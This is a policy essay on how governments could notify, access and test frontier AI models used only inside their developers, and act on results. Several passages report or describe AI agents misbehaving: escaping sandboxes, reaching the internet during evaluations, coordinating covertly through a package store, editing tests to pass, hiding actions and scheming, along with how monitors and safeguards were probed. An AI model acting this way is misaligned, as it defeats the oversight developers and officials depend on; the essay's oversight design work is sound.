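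METR acknowledges that a model is a little safer from thieves if they don't know it exists, and a developer also has commercial reasons to keep a model secret. These are good reasons to send the notice to only a few officials, but weaker reasons to send no notice at all, because hundreds of people at the company know about a model by the time it is in wide internal use.

A developer could also accidentally fail to report an event. Knowledge can get lost inside a company, as it did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, so a promise that "the company" will notify testers is rather weak. The agreement should name one senior person to send the notices, and that person needs to see the records of permissions, computing use and test results.

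If testers hear nothing for three months, they also can't tell whether no model met a trigger or the developer failed to report one. The agreement could require a signed monthly statement that either lists the models that met a trigger or confirms that there were none. A developer that wanted to hide a model would then have to lie in writing, which is a much bigger step than staying silent. The calendar trigger already has this advantage because the developer must name a model on a known date. This is the best reason to include it, whatever else the agreement contains.

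Testers can check some of what developers tell them. Employees may report violations, and Kwon and Casper think they may be the only reliable source on them, which makes legal protection for employees essential. Published figures can also help. If a company reported that AI led a quarter of its research, but the best model it had shown officials performed badly at research tasks, the officials should ask whether it had a model they hadn't seen.

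A developer also needs a reason to volunteer information that nobody else would discover. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy or help with security in return. Help with security would be an especially good incentive, because the developer of a powerful internal model has good reason to fear theft.

### When a new version counts as a new model

After testers examine a model, the developer will usually keep changing it. Staff may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, such as the company's own code. Kwon and Casper note that one internal model can split into several variants that develop separately. No customers depend on a stable version, so little slows these changes.

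Nobody could test every variant, but letting the developer decide which changes matter creates a loophole. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through new tools. As Kwon and Casper explain, the developer judges what is material, and it could judge each small change immaterial even as the changes add up to a material one.

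Suppose each weekly update raises a model's test score by 3%, and only a rise of at least 10% counts as material. If the developer compares each version with the one before, no update counts, even though the score is 34% higher after ten weeks. If it compares each version with the last one that testers examined, the fourth update counts, because the score has risen 12.6% by then.

The rule should therefore always use the last tested version as its starting point. A version could count as a new model if, compared with that one,

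- it scores at least 10% higher on any of the agreed tests;
- it has had at least 10% more training compute;
- it has lost a safeguard or gained a kind of permission that the tested version lacked; or
- 90 days have passed and the model has changed at all.

The percentages are illustrative, and the parties would need to adjust them with experience. The four conditions cover different problems. UK AISI's work on Mythos Preview shows why scores matter, because only the later of the two versions it tested could finish the Cooling Tower range. The compute condition covers improvements that the agreed tests don't measure. The safeguards condition is needed because a small amount of extra training can make a model much more willing to do harm without making it more capable.

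Variants of the same underlying model could share a test, as long as testers receive the one with the fewest safeguards and the widest permissions. For Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, this would be Mythos 5.1. Another variant with special skills, such as one trained on hacking, would probably meet the first condition and need its own test.

Checkpoints need different treatment while training continues, because nearly all of them would count as new models under these conditions and most last only a few days. It would be more practical to test them on the quarterly calendar and let testers choose two from the same training run, about a month apart, to see whether any bad behaviour was increasing.

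Testers also wouldn't always need to examine a new version in full. They could repeat a short set of tests and continue only if the results had changed. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview suggests that a short check is feasible, though it can miss important behaviour. The developer's test scores could determine when a check is due, and testers could repeat some of those tests to confirm the scores.

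Sometimes the model stays the same but the developer uses it differently. The Hugging Face attack depended on agents working together, so if testers have only seen a model work alone, the developer should treat it as a new model before letting many copies communicate.

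## Giving testers access to a model that has not left the company

A developer preparing to release a model builds much of what an outside tester needs, including customer accounts, instructions and a programming interface (a connection through which customers' software can send requests to the model). It can give officials access to these a few weeks before the release. If only staff use the model, the developer may have built none of them. The model may run only on the internal network, and the documentation may be little more than what engineers have told each other.

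An internal model also has no final version to test, and staff might switch to a new version every week. Checking the final version can be difficult even for a product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in that model's safeguards, but UK AISI could not properly check whether the final configuration worked. The developer of an internal model should therefore set one version aside with its instructions and tools, keep it unchanged during the test, and state in writing how it differs from the version in use.

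When a model has no launch date, testers have less need to rush, but the developer has less reason to lend them its engineers. Even so, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning.

### Forms of access

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model on its own computers and testers send it requests remotely. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to the software that lets it work as a coding agent, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. With these, testers can measure what a model can do and get some idea of why it does it.

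Remote access leaves the weights where they are, so it adds little risk that they will be stolen. A thief could still steal a tester's login, or collect enough of the model's answers to train an imitation. The developer can reduce both risks by accepting requests only from a few known computers and limiting the number of requests. But the developer can also read every request, which could reveal the testers' methods. In a comment on a December 2023 NIST request for information, Apollo Research argued that a search for dangerous capabilities works only if developers don't know those methods. Otherwise they may tune the model to pass, perhaps without meaning to, and leave the underlying problem in place.

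With any form of access, testers can ask for a version with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. For an internal-only model, this may be the easiest version to supply, because staff may already be using it. It also carries a greater security risk, because a stolen login would expose a more dangerous model and the model itself is more likely to cause harm. OpenAI has reported that its models reached the public internet during external cyber evaluations run with reduced safeguards. A developer could reasonably insist that such tests run on computers with no route to the internet.

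Testers who work on the developer's premises can see much more. They can try the model with the company's own tools, compare checkpoints, read records and ask an engineer what a strange log entry means. Little needs to leave the building, and the developer can watch the testers work. But they may see secrets unrelated to the model, so the developer has to trust them as it would new employees. On-site access also doesn't guarantee enough time. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

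Classified facilities suit test questions that officials can't show to the developer. A test built around real weaknesses in a defence network, for example, would be useful to an attacker. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support classified testing but doesn't explain how a model gets into the facility. The developer could deliver a copy of the weights, or run the model on its own secure servers and connect them to the facility. Delivering the weights would create a copy that the developer doesn't control, although it would be in a building designed to protect secrets. In either case, testers would probably have to work without most of the developer's internal tools and the engineers who understand them. Classified facilities are therefore good for short hacking tests but poor for observing how the model behaves in everyday use inside the company.

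The deepest form is "white-box" access, which lets testers see a model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling a request) and its gradients (how its output would change if each weight changed slightly), as well as its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that this allows the most accurate evaluations because it gives evaluators many more methods. It might, for instance, help them find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. The paper also supports letting evaluators fine-tune a model when its users could do so, as a developer's staff certainly could.

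White-box access is also the most dangerous for the developer. The same paper warns that an evaluator with activations and gradients could reconstruct parts of the model, potentially even its weights. But the developer can let testers run white-box experiments without giving them a copy of the weights, either on its premises or through an interface to its servers.

For an internal-only model, it is probably best for testers to work on the developer's premises, using white-box tools on the developer's machines, and to run a short classified test of the model's hacking ability. Delivering the weights to the government should be a last resort, because a copy outside the company, possibly the first, would give thieves a new target.

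### Why the model alone is not enough

Apollo Research told NIST that evaluations should cover the whole AI system, including every "affordance" it could realistically have. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world, such as a web search tool or a large number of users. However, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier tests simply treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user with a question would.

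An agent used inside its developer may be able to run code, search company documents, start training runs and pass work to other agents. It can also use far more computing power than a tester would normally buy. Suppose a model solves a research problem in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries it three times will probably see three failures. An engineer who runs 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one solution (1 − 0.95^50). If the engineer can recognise a correct answer, this is nearly as good as having a model that succeeds every time.

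Testers also need many tasks to observe rare misbehaviour. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, its monitors flagged more serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra about once every 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a tester who ran 200 similar tasks would have only a 12% chance of seeing even one case, and would need nearly 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance. A developer's staff can easily run that many in a day. Reviewing what the model has already done therefore takes much less effort than waiting for the misbehaviour to happen again.

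Testers of an internal-only model would therefore need several things besides the model:

- the internal tool set, with the standing instructions that staff give the model and a list of its permissions;
- a computing budget similar to that of the heaviest internal users;
- records of use, including a random sample as well as the cases that monitoring software flagged;
- incident reports, including minor ones and those from training;
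- the developer's own test results and any internal criticism of them; and
- private conversations with staff who use the model.

Testers shouldn't get the model's real internal permissions, because these could give an agent under test control of a working training cluster. The developer can instead build a copy of the relevant systems with fake credentials and nothing valuable in it.

METR has received much of this kind of evidence from Anthropic. For a 2025 review, it received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. For its review of the February 2026 risk report, it had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October it asked for more. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the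 training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

Some misbehaviour depends on a developer's internal tools, as it did when Internal Model 1's agents used OpenAI's package store. Government testers therefore need access to those tools when they test a model that staff use with them. A developer could fairly object to giving that access for a model about to go on sale, since customers won't get the tools either.

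### Tests that fit internal use

In June, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, which The Decoder lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. Most biological weapons tests measure whether a model would help a malicious customer. An internal-only model has no customers, so these tests matter less for it, as do tests of whether it refuses harmful requests. Testers should still spend a few hours measuring how much information about biological weapons the model can provide, since anyone who stole the weights would get that information too. They should spend most of their time on the other three areas.

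Cyber tests should resemble the environment where the model is used. Standard hacking challenges let testers compare it with other models, but testers could also simulate the developer's own network. The most useful finding would be whether the model can escape its sandbox, obtain credentials it shouldn't have, or reach the systems that store model weights.

Testers can measure a model's ability to do AI research by giving it tasks that the developer's researchers have recently finished, such as speeding up a training program or finding out why an experiment failed. Those researchers know how long each task took them and how good the result was. The tasks should be unpublished, or the model may have seen the answers in training. Testers should also record how much help the model needed and how long it took to check the model's work.

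Testing whether a model exceeds its authorised scope is harder, because a model may stay within its limits only because the test gave it no reason to break them. Testers have to give it a long, difficult task in which breaking a limit would help. For example, they could ask it to fix a program without changing the tests, and make one of the tests impossible to pass. They would count how often it edits the test, hides what it did, or looks for a way around the restriction.

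The wording of the instructions can change the result, as OpenAI's complaint about the British runs suggests, so a good design would include one version that states the limit plainly and another that leaves the model to infer it. Breaking a plainly stated rule is worse, but staff often give vague instructions, so both results are informative. Apollo Research recommends repeating each experiment and averaging over differently worded prompts with the same meaning, because small changes in wording can have surprisingly large effects. Some runs should also involve many agents with shared storage.

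Testers could also find out whether the developer would have noticed the misbehaviour. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. A shorter government test could compare the breaches testers found with the alerts the developer's systems raised.

### An illustrative two-week plan

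The following plan is a hypothetical example. It assumes that eight testers, slightly more than the six METR staff now at Anthropic, spend ten working days on the developer's premises. It includes 40 hacking challenges, the same number as in the American institute's 2024 set, and ten attempts at each simulated network, the same number UK AISI reported for Mythos Preview.

| Working days | Work | Staff | Runs | Output |
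|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm the version and permissions; check that the tools work | 8 | 20 practice runs | A description of the system under test and a list of faults |
| 2–7 | Hacking | 3 | 220: 40 challenges, 5 attempts each, and 2 simulated networks, 10 attempts each | Success rates and the furthest step reached |
| 2–7 | AI research | 2 | 50: 10 tasks, 5 attempts each | Scores and working time compared with the developer's researchers |
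| 2–7 | Staying within authorised scope | 2 | 205: 20 tasks in 2 wordings, 5 attempts each, and 5 runs with 50 agents | Rate and severity of unauthorised actions |
| 2–7 | Records and interviews | 1 | None: 60 flagged records, 60 random ones and 8 interviews | Differences between test behaviour and real use |
| 8–9 | Repeat surprising results and look for causes | 8 | Up to 60 | Corrected results |
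| 10 | Write up and brief the developer | 8 | None | A confidential report and a one-page summary for officials |

This comes to 80 person-days and about 555 runs. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had 18 person-days on site. The tests could run in parallel and overnight, so the testers' time would be a bigger constraint than computing power.

If the model stays within its scope in all 200 single-agent runs, and the runs are independent, testers could be about 95% confident that it breaks the rules in fewer than 1.5% of such runs. The runs aren't fully independent because each task appears ten times, so the real uncertainty is larger. Testers would still detect a problem as common as the simulated attacks in the British test of Astra, but they would quite likely miss one that occurs once in 1,000 tasks unless it left a trace in the records.

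Two weeks is also too short to rule out scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers. A team of six from Apollo Research plans a four-month pilot at OpenAI to study whether its models do this.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers worry most about trade secrets. A detail of how a company trains its model can be valuable to a competitor and also essential for judging a risk. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Developers also want time to act on the findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems before publication.

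Government testers can accept confidentiality terms more easily because their work can be useful even if they don't publish it. They can report to other officials and later release a summary or nothing at all. The White House order of June 2026 makes early government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. An agreement for internal-only models could adopt the same list, though the order doesn't specify what any of the requirements should contain.

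Cybersecurity terms could keep the model off ordinary government networks. Insider-risk terms could cover background checks, a named list of testers, and records of everything they open. A limit on use would stop an agency from using the model for its own work, which is a temptation when the model is good at hacking. Developers will also worry that a tester might take a job with a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods in its rules for private assessors, and government testers could accept similar ones.

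Some records may be too sensitive to show even to trusted testers. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing across organisations without sharing the data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous evaluation when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains that OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyse non-public data without seeing or copying it.

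Suppose testers want to know how often agents tried to reach a blocked website. The developer gives them a made-up sample in the same format as its real records, and the testers write a program that counts the attempts. The developer checks the program, runs it on the real records and sends back the weekly totals. The testers learn whether the attempts are increasing without reading the company's code.

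This works well for questions that testers already know how to ask, but in May 2026 nobody outside OpenAI would have thought to count messages between agents in a package store. The developer can also refuse to run a program or leave out some of the records. The agreement with OpenMined is for research, so it is too early to treat it as a finished service. The method could reduce how much testers need to see, but they would still have to read some records themselves.

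### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised something close to the access described here, but to private organisations. After Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators, Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators can watch models develop during training, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

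The first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and they already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is a better template for a government agreement. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

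OpenAI's version, from 16 November, is narrower. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each have a defined topic, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Still, most people wouldn't call this employee-like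 access, and the limits would have made the May warnings about the message board harder to find.

Government staff could use much the same arrangements. Once Anthropic has set up laptops, permissions and redaction rules for six people from METR, adding two from CAISI should be fairly easy. Officials would also have security clearances and be somewhat independent, since the developer wouldn't choose or pay them.

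But developers have reasons to treat officials differently from a non-profit. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry and California has sued OpenAI, so a company's lawyers will ask whether what testers see could end up in court. The agreement would need to say when testers may pass information to other agencies, and it couldn't honestly promise that they would not report a crime. Customers might also object to officials working near their data, which is a good reason to keep that data off limits, as Anthropic does with METR.

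CAISI also couldn't afford it at present. Six people at each of the five companies with agreements would mean 30 people in total. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $7.5 million a year, three-quarters of the centre's budget.

A less demanding option is to let the private evaluators brief officials. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce will not be able to publish its results on internal-only models. A clause letting it share them confidentially with CAISI would require very little of OpenAI, and officials would learn something about models they might otherwise never hear of.

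## Acting on a result when no release is waiting

Finding out that an internal-only model is dangerous achieves little unless somebody acts on it. With a product, both sides are working towards a launch date, which solves much of the problem. Testers get the model a few weeks before launch and report any faults to the developer, which then fixes them, adds safeguards, postpones the launch or accepts the risk. The agreement doesn't need to set a deadline, because testers know their findings will be much less useful after the launch, and the developer knows that customers and journalists will soon be looking for the same faults. The pressure to fix faults continues after launch. ChatGPT Agent was already on sale when CAISI found a way to hijack it, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

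If the government and the developer disagree about a finding before a launch, the public can't use the model until the dispute is settled, but a model that staff already use keeps running in the meantime. If an internal model did 50,000 tasks a week and misbehaved as often as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, about once in 1,600 tasks, it would misbehave about 31 times during each week of the dispute.

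Withdrawing the model would also disrupt the work that depends on it, so the managers who have to approve the withdrawal have a reason to doubt the finding. Repairing the model may not be enough. If staff have used it for three months, the company may need to check the code the model wrote and replace any passwords it could have copied. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has done this, because they have no product to try.

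### From private feedback to a pause

An extended agreement would therefore have to specify in advance what happens after a bad result. The mildest consequence is private feedback, which the US institute planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. This suits minor faults, and developers have often acted on it, but a developer can ignore it without anyone outside finding out.

The agreement could require the developer to reply in writing within, say, ten working days. For each finding, the developer would either accept the result and state what it will change and by when, or give its evidence for disagreeing. This would take little effort and would make it harder for a finding to get lost inside the company, as the warnings about the message board did at OpenAI. No public text requires or prevents such a reply.

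Testers could also notify the security agencies. If a model can break into a common type of server, the NSA and CISA need to know so that they can help protect those servers and advise the developer on guarding the weights. The May 2026 agreements let evaluators from other parts of government take part, so these agencies may sometimes have the result already. A developer would want written limits on how the agencies could use the result.

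A more serious result could lead to agreed limits on internal use. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in more than one test run in 100. The developer might then bar it from running code on the training cluster and require a person to approve each of its actions until testers have checked a fix. Staff could still use it for less risky work.

The unpublished August framework may already include something similar. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected accounts of it. Officials reportedly asked companies for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which suggests that the framework, like the order, is tied to launches. During a review of up to 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean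 the company's own staff, but the word could also refer to government employees, or the limit could apply only to the copy under review.

If Nolan is right, the framework temporarily limits internal use because of the review itself, not because of a bad result. The limit would give the developer a reason to help testers finish quickly, much as a launch date does. It would also disrupt work at a developer whose staff depend on the model, and a developer with no planned launch could avoid that disruption by not submitting the model.

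The strongest consequence is an agreed pause, in which the developer stops using the model and perhaps stops training it. OpenAI has paused internal deployment on its own initiative, so the idea is plausible. The parties would need to agree on which results trigger a pause, who decides, and how it ends. Few developers would accept a pause with no end date, so it might last until testers have repeated the failed tests or 30 days have passed, whichever comes first.

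Executive Order 14409 doesn't prevent such a pause. It disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, and a pause that a developer has agreed to is not mandatory. But officials couldn't use the order to impose a pause either. Although the disclaimer mentions the development, publication, release and distribution of models and not their internal use, that omission doesn't give the government the power to license internal use.

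| Consequence | What the developer would do | Position under the present US arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | Consider the findings | Established practice |
| Written reply | Answer each finding by a set date | Possible by consent; not required in any public text |
| Notice to security agencies | Accept that the NSA or CISA will see serious results | Possible, since other agencies can take part in tests |
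| Agreed limits on internal use | Remove permissions or reduce use until a retest | Possible by consent; the August framework reportedly limits staff access during a review |
| Agreed pause | Stop internal use, and perhaps training, for a fixed period | Possible by consent; the order gives no power to impose one |

### The export control directive

The White House order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after President Trump signed it, Anthropic announced that the government had directed the company to suspend all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the government restricted internal use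 without the company's consent.

It was a crude way to act on a fault, however. The government was apparently concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the measure barred even harmless foreign employees from using the model and let their American colleagues continue, however dangerous it was. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all its customers. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reports that the company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found only a few minor flaws, all previously known. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier model launches.

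The public has only Anthropic's description of the demonstration, so it is hard to judge whether the government overreacted. Anthropic also complained that officials had given it no specific details of their concern. Whoever was right, a written finding and a few days to reply would have helped both sides.

### Why a developer would sign, and why it might leave

A developer might join just to get better tests, like the one that exposed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Government testers may also know from classified sources which weaknesses foreign intelligence services are exploiting. For an internal-only model, access to that knowledge may be the best reason to take part, since a company would struggle to defend its weights against a foreign state alone.

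Participation could also help a company sell to the government. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) find no penalty in the order for staying out, but these lawyers warn that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early federal help with cybersecurity and being chosen as trusted partners. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in June, includes a "procurement gate", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute warns that the gate, like the proposal's evaluations and audits, depends on prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated. Such a gate would need an agreed test, for instance.

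These rewards go to companies rather than to models. A developer could earn them by submitting its products for testing without disclosing its internal models, unless the government made the rewards conditional on notice of those models too.

Developers may also hope for credit with regulators. A company under investigation could show that it had let officials examine its models and had followed their advice. Some may take part because they would rather help write voluntary terms now than have Congress write binding ones after the next serious incident.

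OpenAI evidently values the American centre, CAISI. In June it called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and one of its executives, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's testing. But OpenAI may also have preferred a civilian body it knew to the security agencies that were gaining influence over the tests.

The first drawback is delay. At the pace of progress that Anthropic estimates, one doubling every four months, a 30-day review takes a quarter of the doubling time. The delay is much less of a drawback if the developer's staff may keep using the model, perhaps with fewer permissions, during testing.

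Leaks are another worry. The order promises confidentiality, but *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Wiley, 2026) notes that the order left the details for later, including how officials would protect model weights and trade secrets. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need some other legal basis for a claim. It would therefore be sensible to put the protections in a binding contract, even if the rest of the agreement remains voluntary.

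Political exposure may be the most serious drawback at present, at least for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company in February after it refused to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In April the administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A company in this position might well hesitate to give officials a detailed record of its worst model's behaviour. Even a company on good terms with the White House can't know which officials will have access to that record in six months.

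### How voluntary the reviews are

Wiley thinks participation may prove "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, goes further. Nolan quotes him calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

For products, some evidence supports them. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. A developer that had just watched Anthropic switch off its two best models would probably take such a request seriously, whatever the order says about licensing.

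The pressure is much weaker for an internal-only model. Officials can delay a launch, withhold a contract or criticise a company in public, but first they need to know that the model exists. If the developer has disclosed it, as Anthropic did with Model 2, officials can press the company as they would over a product. If the developer has told nobody, taking part is entirely optional. Heavier pressure could make the problem worse, because a company will be slower to send a voluntary notice if it expects an order to follow. This is a good reason to promise that most results will have limited consequences.

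Smaller developers have had to decide with even less information. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said in August that companies outside the White House briefing could find it complicated to decide whether to opt in. They would have to guess how the government treats a bad result.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026 the administration reportedly restricted CAISI and stopped its public reports. The claim appears to come from a Wall Street Journal story by Amrith Ramkumar, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. About a week after Trump signed the order, Ramkumar reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order, and to take down its May announcement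 about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

CAISI continued to evaluate models and work with other agencies, so officials had stopped only its reports. Some saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over evaluation. That interpretation, like the instruction, comes from unnamed people, and the White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it in her reply.

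According to the Associated Press story in La Nación, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the centre was still not publishing its research in November. The White House had finalised its framework in August, so the halt seems to have continued after the original reason for it had ended. But Scale AI published its chemistry benchmark in October through a partnership with the centre, so some joint work still reaches the public.

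Secrecy makes it much harder for outsiders to learn anything from a test. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores, described the methods and warned that the testers had had limited time, so a reader could disagree with it. If officials announce only that they have "reviewed" a model, the reader can't tell whether it did well or badly, which version the officials saw or whether the developer fixed anything. By publishing its results on GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI gave outsiders a reason to doubt OpenAI's reassuring account of the model.

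Outside researchers can't test an internal-only model, so an official report may be the only independent evidence they get. But developers will be more reluctant to show such a model to testers if they expect a report about it, and full results could help attackers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a short statement some months after the test. It wouldn't need to name the model, but it would give the dates of the test, the subjects covered, the kind of access testers had, and whether the developer acted on every serious finding.

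### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord with the safety commitments that the Biden administration obtained from similar companies in 2023.

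Each company commits to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

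None of these commitments explicitly mentions internal use. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for monitoring "during training and deployment". A model like OpenAI's Internal Model 1 is therefore covered during training, which is more than the testing agreements clearly provide. A finished model that staff use is covered if "deployment" includes internal use. If it means only release, monitoring could stop when training ends and not resume unless the company releases the model. The companies could prevent this by adding "including internal use" to their own standards.

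The auditor checks whether the company's controls work and need not test the model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Those meetings could cause legal trouble. Crowell & Moring point out that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

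In La Nación, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asks what role government testing still has if companies run their own evaluations and hire outsiders to do more. One answer is that officials, unlike hired auditors, can't lose a contract for being too critical. They can also use classified tests and alert other agencies. The board committee could still be useful to them, because it is supposed to get problems fixed whether or not a launch is coming. An extended agreement could require that serious findings go to that committee as well as to the engineers, and that its chair sign the company's written reply.

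In November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor whether the companies were keeping their promises. On 3 December its AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates for the internal teams, auditors and board reviews. CNA reports that the companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House's summary of the meeting mentions no official check on any of this. The Super Intelligence Force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due within 120 days of the force's creation (around 1 February), could cover monitoring.

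The signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Until then, a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps private criticism, but no legal penalty.

### Signs that an extended agreement is failing

The clearest warning would be a developer reporting new internal models for a period in which it sent no notifications. Suppose a company's quarterly risk report describes two models that only its staff use, and CAISI has heard of neither. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as both models falling below the agreed trigger, but it should be able to explain that within a day. If it can't, either the trigger is wrong or somebody is ignoring it.

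Testers should also track how long the developer's staff have used each model before testing starts. If that period grows from 10 days to 40 and then to 70, the arrangement is moving back towards testing before release, even if the developer is right to attribute the delays to the complexity of its newer models.

Incidents offer another check. If a company discloses that its model broke into somebody's network and testers had never heard of the model, the notices are failing. If testers had examined it and found nothing, the tests may be too short or the access too narrow. Even good testers miss some rare faults, so one such miss proves little, but three in a year would be hard to excuse.

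A developer's replies can also get worse in less obvious ways. The same fault might appear in version after version, each time with a promise to fix it in the next one. Testers might get fewer records than before, or access only to the version with every safeguard switched on. If two years of tests produce several serious findings and none leads to more than private feedback, the stronger consequences probably won't be used in practice.

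The government could also cause the agreement to fail by leaving the centre without a permanent director, postponing tests for lack of staff or using a confidential result in an unrelated dispute with the company. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor would have good reason to stop sending notices.

Only the two parties would see most of these signs, and both might prefer not to mention them. CAISI could publish five figures for each company every year: notices received, tests completed, the median number of days between the start of internal use and the start of testing, serious findings, and overdue replies. These figures would reveal nothing about how any model works, and a journalist could quickly compare them with the company's own reports.

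## Laws that reach models without a release

A developer that quietly stops sending notices under a voluntary testing agreement breaks no law. Legislators could require developers to tell officials about their internal models, let officials test them, or both. American laws so far have focused almost entirely on reporting and don't require developers to hand over a model. European law gives officials the power to test models and fine companies that refuse, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether this power applies to a model used only inside its developer.

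### The federal reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Secretary to collect "information, reports, or records" from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models (Federal Register, 2023). These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception.

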